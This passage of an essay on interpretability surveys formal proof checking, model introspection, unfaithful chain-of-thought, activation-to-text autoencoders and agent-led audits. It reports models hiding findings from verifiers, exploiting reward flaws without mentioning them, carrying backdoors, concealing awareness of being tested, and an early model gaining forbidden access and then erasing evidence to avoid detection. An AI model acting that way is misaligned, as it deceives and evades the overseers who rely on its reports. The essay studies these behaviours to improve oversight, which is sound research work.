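Even a perfect verifier checks only what the prover submits. A model that has found four dangerous inputs can report only three, and all three will pass. It can also select which valid explanation to report. In the earlier four-neuron network, neuron A alone reproduces the output when both inputs are on, and so do B and C together. A model could hide A's role by presenting B and C, and the explanation would pass. The verifier could require proof that the list of dangerous inputs is complete, but that is a claim about all inputs, which is harder to check.

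Someone also has to state the claim formally, and even in mathematics they can get it wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's last theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the false version as a well-formed statement, though nobody could prove it.

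Longer statements are harder to check. The company Axiom used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. In a post, one writer said they had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the most exotic groups.

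In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found that 42% of the 372 results OpenAI released in October 2026 came with a complete Lean certificate, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Xena reported a month later that the Lean code for about 38 of 290 theorems didn't state the main result of the corresponding paper, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. The checks are still valuable. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

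It is easy to state formally that a network never outputs a particular word, but nobody has a formal definition of what it means for a network never to deceive its user. A model could prove a precise claim that resembles the one people care about but leaves out the case that matters.

### Checking without understanding

A proof can establish a claim while revealing nothing about why it is true. In the example with the two lists of acquaintances, the verifier learns that the lists differ but not where. Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes how a mathematician who had proved a famous conjecture could use a related method to convince experts of this. The experts would become statistically certain that the proof existed, but would learn nothing about it except an upper limit on its length.

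AI-written proofs can have a similar effect without hiding anything. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's last theorem has 13 million lines, which would fill about 325,000 pages at 40 lines each. According to the Xena post, an attempt to check it ran out of memory, and the check succeeded only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Mathematicians who want to know why the theorem is true still have Wiles's proof and decades of explanations by other people, but nobody has written anything like that for most trained networks.

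This is a problem for the content premise. Someone with a reliable verifier and a sufficiently powerful prover could get a checked answer to every question about a network's behaviour. The premise implies that they would then have a complete explanation, even though they might have no idea how the network works.

Many mathematicians consider this difference essential. In a declaration published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), 25 Fields medallists call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but object that AI companies rush to announce solutions without the long process of discussion and simplification that eventually turns a result into something a student can learn. William Thurston, another Fields medallist, made the basic point in 1994: "What we are producing is human understanding" (quoted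 in Collas, 2026).

Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that what counts as understanding has always changed. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups was already too long for any one mathematician to absorb fully, and Nguyen expects groups of people to interpret AI proofs in the same way. That is plausible, but people wrote the original proof for other people to read, while Lean's kernel accepts a valid proof whether or not people can read it. Developers can train models to be clearer. Amit and colleagues report that in 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues made language models' answers easier for people to follow by training the models together with a verifier.

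## What language models report correctly about their own workings

A model's account of itself can be useful without a proof if people know how often such accounts are right. Researchers can measure this for questions whose answers they can check independently, and several teams have done so since 2025. Their experiments bear on the no-help premise because they show whether people can learn anything from a model's reports that an outside investigator with the same resources would miss.

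### Three requirements for introspection

Belinda Li, an AI researcher at MIT, defines introspection in the blog post *Introspective Interpretability*. (The post is dated 5 February 2024 but discusses papers from late 2025, so it probably dates from 2026.) Li's example is a medical model that tends to change its diagnosis to whatever the user suggests.

- Self-consistency means that the model's description of itself is accurate. This model should report that the user's suggestion is influencing its diagnosis.
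- Causality means that the description and the behaviour change together. If developers train the model to ignore suggestions, its description should change too. If they only train it to state that it ignores suggestions, it should start ignoring them.
- Privileged access means that the model describes itself better than another model with equal resources, which sees its inputs and outputs, can describe it. Otherwise the model might just be running itself and reporting the results, which an outsider could do as well.

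Li accepts that nobody may be able to enforce causality for every kind of change.

The case for introspection draws on the success of ChatGPT, which brought mostly years-old technology to the public through a simple chat window. Interpretability tools still require specialists, and Li suggests that the model itself could become the interface to its internals. A doctor could then ask the model what led to a diagnosis and ask follow-up questions. Li also expects a model to need fewer training examples than an outsider to explain its internals, because it already uses the activations that an outsider would first have to learn to read.

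Li writes that introspective methods beat external ones "by definition", since a model counts as introspective only if it has privileged access to its own workings. That leaves open whether any model has such access. Training a model to explain itself also changes the model, so the explanations it learned may no longer be true of it.

### Training a model to explain itself

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026, first appeared November 2025), Li, Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the target model fixed. They trained copies of it, and other models, to answer three kinds of question about the original.

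1. What does this feature respond to? A feature here is a direction in the residual stream that a sparse autoencoder has found. The correct answers came from Neuronpedia, a public collection of descriptions that language models wrote after seeing text that activates each feature.
2. What happens if someone replaces part of the computation? The target completes "Paris is the capital of", but with some activations taken from a run on "Rome is the capital of". The researchers recorded whether the answer changed, and to what.
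3. Does this part of the input matter? The researchers added a hint such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question and compared the target's answers with and without it.

For the first two kinds of question, the feature or activation itself replaced a word in the explainer's prompt. The target model was Llama-3.1-8B for questions about features and Qwen3-8B for the other two kinds. Each model also served as the outside explainer for the other.

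| Question | Target model, trained to explain itself | Other model, trained to explain the target | Target model, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features (score out of 100 from an AI judge) | 76 | 70 | 40 |
| Replaced activations (exactly right) | 64% | 54% | 5% |
| Removed hints (exactly right) | 83% | 58% | 9% |

Training made far more difference than the choice of explainer. Self-explanation had an advantage, but the explainer didn't have to be a copy of the target to share it. Llama-3-8B, an earlier version of the target, scored 77 on features, as good as the target's own score. Llama-3.1-70B, which is almost nine times as large as the target, scored only 64, but this rose to 74 when Li and colleagues first trained a conversion layer to translate the target's activations into the larger model's format. Much of the advantage on features therefore seems to come from having similar activations,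 and a dissimilar model can make up part of it with more training.

The hint result has a different explanation, because in that task the explainer receives only the text of the question. A copy of Qwen can compute what Qwen would answer without the hint, while Llama can only estimate it. But Li's definition also lets an outsider run the target. Running it twice, once with the hint and once without, shows with certainty whether the hint changed the answer, whereas self-explanation was right 83% of the time.

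The same is true of the replaced activations, which take one modified run to check. The researchers needed correct answers to train and test on, so they had to choose questions whose answers took little computation to find. No hardness theorem applies to such questions, so a wrong answer can't be a sign of a theoretical limit. Success on them also doesn't show that a model could tell people whether it would behave dangerously on some untested input.

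Self-explanation could save more work on features, since good descriptions take a lot of effort to produce. With only 0.8% of the training data, Llama reached 71% of its final score from the judge, while Qwen reached 35% of its own, lower final score. Li and colleagues examined 100 of the explainer's descriptions that the judge had scored zero and attributed only about 27 of the failures to the explainer. In about 44 cases, the reference description was poor or wrong. For example, one feature responded to phrases such as "rather than", which the explainer correctly described as comparisons and contrasts, but the reference description was "technical terms about computing". Most of the other cases involved mistakes by the judge or features that were active too rarely to characterise.

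Other tests of privileged access have given conflicting results. Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a stronger model trained on the same records of that behaviour. Siyuan Song and colleagues (2025) asked models about grammar, and found that a model's stated judgements of sentences matched its own word probabilities no better than they matched those of similar models. The results may depend on the kind of question and on whether the models had been trained to answer it.

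### Planted concepts and learned preferences

Researchers can test whether a model notices its own internal state by changing that state and asking the model about it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (*Transformer Circuits Thread*, October 2025). For one concept, Lindsey took the difference between the activations for a text in capitals and those for the same text in ordinary letters. Lindsey added this difference to the activations of a model that was answering an unrelated prompt, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. In a successful trial, the model reported something connected with loudness or shouting.

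The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the most favourable strength and layer. In 100 control runs with no injection, it never reported an injected thought. In the successful trials, the model mentioned the injection before the concept had influenced anything it wrote, so it can't have inferred the injection from its own words. The model missed injections that were too weak, and its output became confused when they were too strong.

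This is good evidence that a model's report can depend on an internal state but usually doesn't. No theorem predicts the 80% failure rate, because recognising one of a few dozen concepts from a list of activations is an easy computation. A more likely reason is that ordinary training doesn't reward a model for reporting such states.

Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can report decision weights they have learned. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on example choices, such as between two apartments, that followed randomly chosen weights for features like natural light and quiet surroundings. The examples never stated the weights. When the researchers asked how much each feature mattered, the models' answers tracked the learned weights, though not perfectly. Training the models to report their weights made the answers more accurate, even for decisions they had not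 been specially trained to make.

A harder case involves backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models with a backdoor could sometimes report that they had one, even when the trigger was absent. By default, however, the models couldn't name the trigger. Naming it would be the most valuable help a model could give, since a trigger is easy to check once named.

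The models may have had trouble naming their triggers because they had learned to go from the trigger to the behaviour, and language models often can't recall such a connection in reverse. This is a simpler explanation than the theorem that finding a hidden trigger from the weights is intractable in the worst case, though the theorem could also be relevant. Betley and colleagues found that adding reversed examples to the training data helped models name their triggers, but that wouldn't necessarily work for a trigger that someone had deliberately hidden.

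### Stated reasoning that leaves out the reason

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning is often an incomplete account of how they reached the answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed this by giving models a series of solved multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always A. The models became more likely to choose A on a new question, even when A was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that didn't mention the pattern.

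Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) inserted hints into questions for models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. In a separate experiment, they trained a model in environments where it could get a high reward by exploiting a flaw. It learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of the environments it mentioned the flaw in fewer than 2% of its written solutions.

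The hint experiment by Li and colleagues helps explain such omissions. Removing the hint changed Qwen's answer in about half of the test cases, but Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6% of them before training. After training, it usually predicted correctly whether its answer would change. So a small amount of suitable training can produce reports that ordinary training doesn't.

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that a chatbot's explanation of its answer cannot reflect the weights or activations that produced it, "accurately or otherwise". When a user asks why it gave an answer, the chatbot predicts more text without looking up those weights or activations. Sarkar calls such statements "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they are supposed to describe. In one example, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had supplied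 were real. ChatGPT answered that they were, and the lawyer submitted a brief citing cases that didn't exist.

This is a sound warning to users, but the claim of impossibility is too strong. A transformer that explains an earlier answer in the same conversation uses intermediate results from the earlier text, including the answer, so it has some of the information that Sarkar's argument assumes is missing. The planted concepts show that a model's words can depend on its activations, and the learned decision weights show that a model can describe a preference nobody has stated to it. Sarkar is right that a fluent explanation alone is no evidence of a connection between a model's words and its internal workings.

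Sarkar also notes that people rarely explain their own actions by describing their brains, and that users mostly want to know whether an answer is correct. For that, a description of what a spreadsheet formula does is more useful than an account of how the network wrote it. Sarkar therefore suggests that chatbots present their explanations as arguments for and against an answer, with a warning that the arguments don't describe how the chatbot reached the answer.

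### Translating activations into text

Researchers can train a copy of a model to describe its activations directly, instead of asking the model about them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method that uses two copies of the target model. The verbalizer turns an activation into a short text, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so this stage of training needs no correct descriptions.

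Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The texts revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but didn't say so in its output, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported these findings with other methods. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes a later case in which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview gained access it wasn't supposed to have and then removed the evidence. The translated activations described the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection.

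The texts also contain many false statements. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four sets of verbalizers and reconstructors that Anthropic had released for open models. A judge given only the generated text answered classification questions about the original passage, such as its topic or tense, with 79% to 86% accuracy. The judge also picked the passage's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Yet the passage contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the text's individual claims.

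In one example, the passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The generated text correctly indicated that someone's real name was coming up, but gave the name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. These can't all be right, though a claim that the passage doesn't support can still be true of the activation, since the model might have inferred it.

Lek and colleagues found that such claims became more common as reconstruction improved. This can happen because a wrong name that resembles the right one can help the reconstructor, and the training reward doesn't penalise the error. A text can identify an activation without explaining it, just as an ISBN identifies a book without describing its contents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) expresses the same concern in its title.

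The reward can also fail to credit true and useful statements. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The text "it points east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but the reconstructor must make a single guess, and its average squared error is the same as without the text. Lek and colleagues changed the task so that the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation. If the copy lies somewhere between north and east, the text shows that the answer is east, so the verbalizer gets credit for it. This change kept most of the gains in usefulness while slowing the growth of unsupported claims.

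Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer an essay writer's native language, a book's period and a blogger's age. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read translations of a few of its activations than when it read the original text. The activations therefore contained information that Qwen didn't use when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, did far better than Qwen from the original text alone, so the accuracy gained from reading translations may shrink as models improve.

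Another test was to identify the cause of a mistake. Qwen received 30 questions with a black square next to the right answer, followed by one with the square next to a wrong answer. When Qwen got the last question wrong, a judge had to tell from the translated activations whether the square had caused the error. Performance improved early in training and then leveled off, and none of the changes to the method helped.

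Bazzani and Mossing consider three reasons why information may not appear in the text:

- The activation may not contain it. Whether Qwen would have answered differently without the square is a fact about another run, which the activations from this run needn't record. A researcher can find out by doing the other run.
- The reward may not favour it. The texts became less informative about a book's period and about how Qwen solved maths problems as training continued, even though reconstruction kept improving.
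- The verbalizer may not have learned to report it yet. Its reports of planted concepts kept improving for most of the training.

These limits come from access, the training objective and the amount of training. None follows from a result about computation, and researchers have already reduced some of them. For example, a verbalizer that reads activations from many layers is better at reporting a concept planted in an early layer. Bazzani and Mossing made the texts more accurate by rewarding true claims and penalising false ones in a short final phase of training. When they did this throughout training, the texts became vague, because a vague claim is less likely to be wrong.

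### AI agents as interpretability researchers

A model can also investigate networks as people do, by running experiments. In the 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata had started, GPT-4 wrote the neuron descriptions. Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues later built an agent that designs its own experiments on image models, and it described neurons about as well as human experts did.

Agents can now take on whole investigations. In a 2025 test at Anthropic, an agent had to discover what was wrong with a model that researchers had secretly trained to have a bad goal. It succeeded in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when a second agent combined the findings of many attempts. This suggests the single agent often failed because it didn't explore enough possibilities. On a similar benchmark in 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents did better with translated activations than with other tools,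 and could succeed even without seeing the data that had made the model misbehave.

Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent to choose neurons relevant to a given safety problem, based on descriptions of what activates each neuron and what it contributes. They also used neurons to study "unlearning", training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, often through a mechanism that resembles a backdoor.

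In all these cases, people had planted the behaviour or could check the result in some other way. The agents show that a model can do useful interpretability research faster than people. They don't show that an agent has any advantage in studying a copy of itself, because none of these experiments compared that with studying a different network.

### Where practice stands

The leading companies now put less effort into complete explanations and rely more on partial ones. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on safety. Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey explains that the team used to aim mainly to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but now favours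 work likely to help with safety within 18 months.

A full account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, according to Lindsey, but the reasons for the change are mostly practical. Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so reading what models write may catch fewer problems. Some models have also attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. Translating activations into text is proving feasible, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on it.

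Lindsey doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, and the rate of false claims in the published tests supports that judgement. Translating every token of a long conversation also takes too much computation. Averaging the activations over a stretch of text reduces the computation, but Bazzani and Mossing found that it can hide a signal that appears at only one point. Li and colleagues recommend checking a model's self-descriptions with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. They also warn that a model that understands its own workings better might be better at deceiving people.
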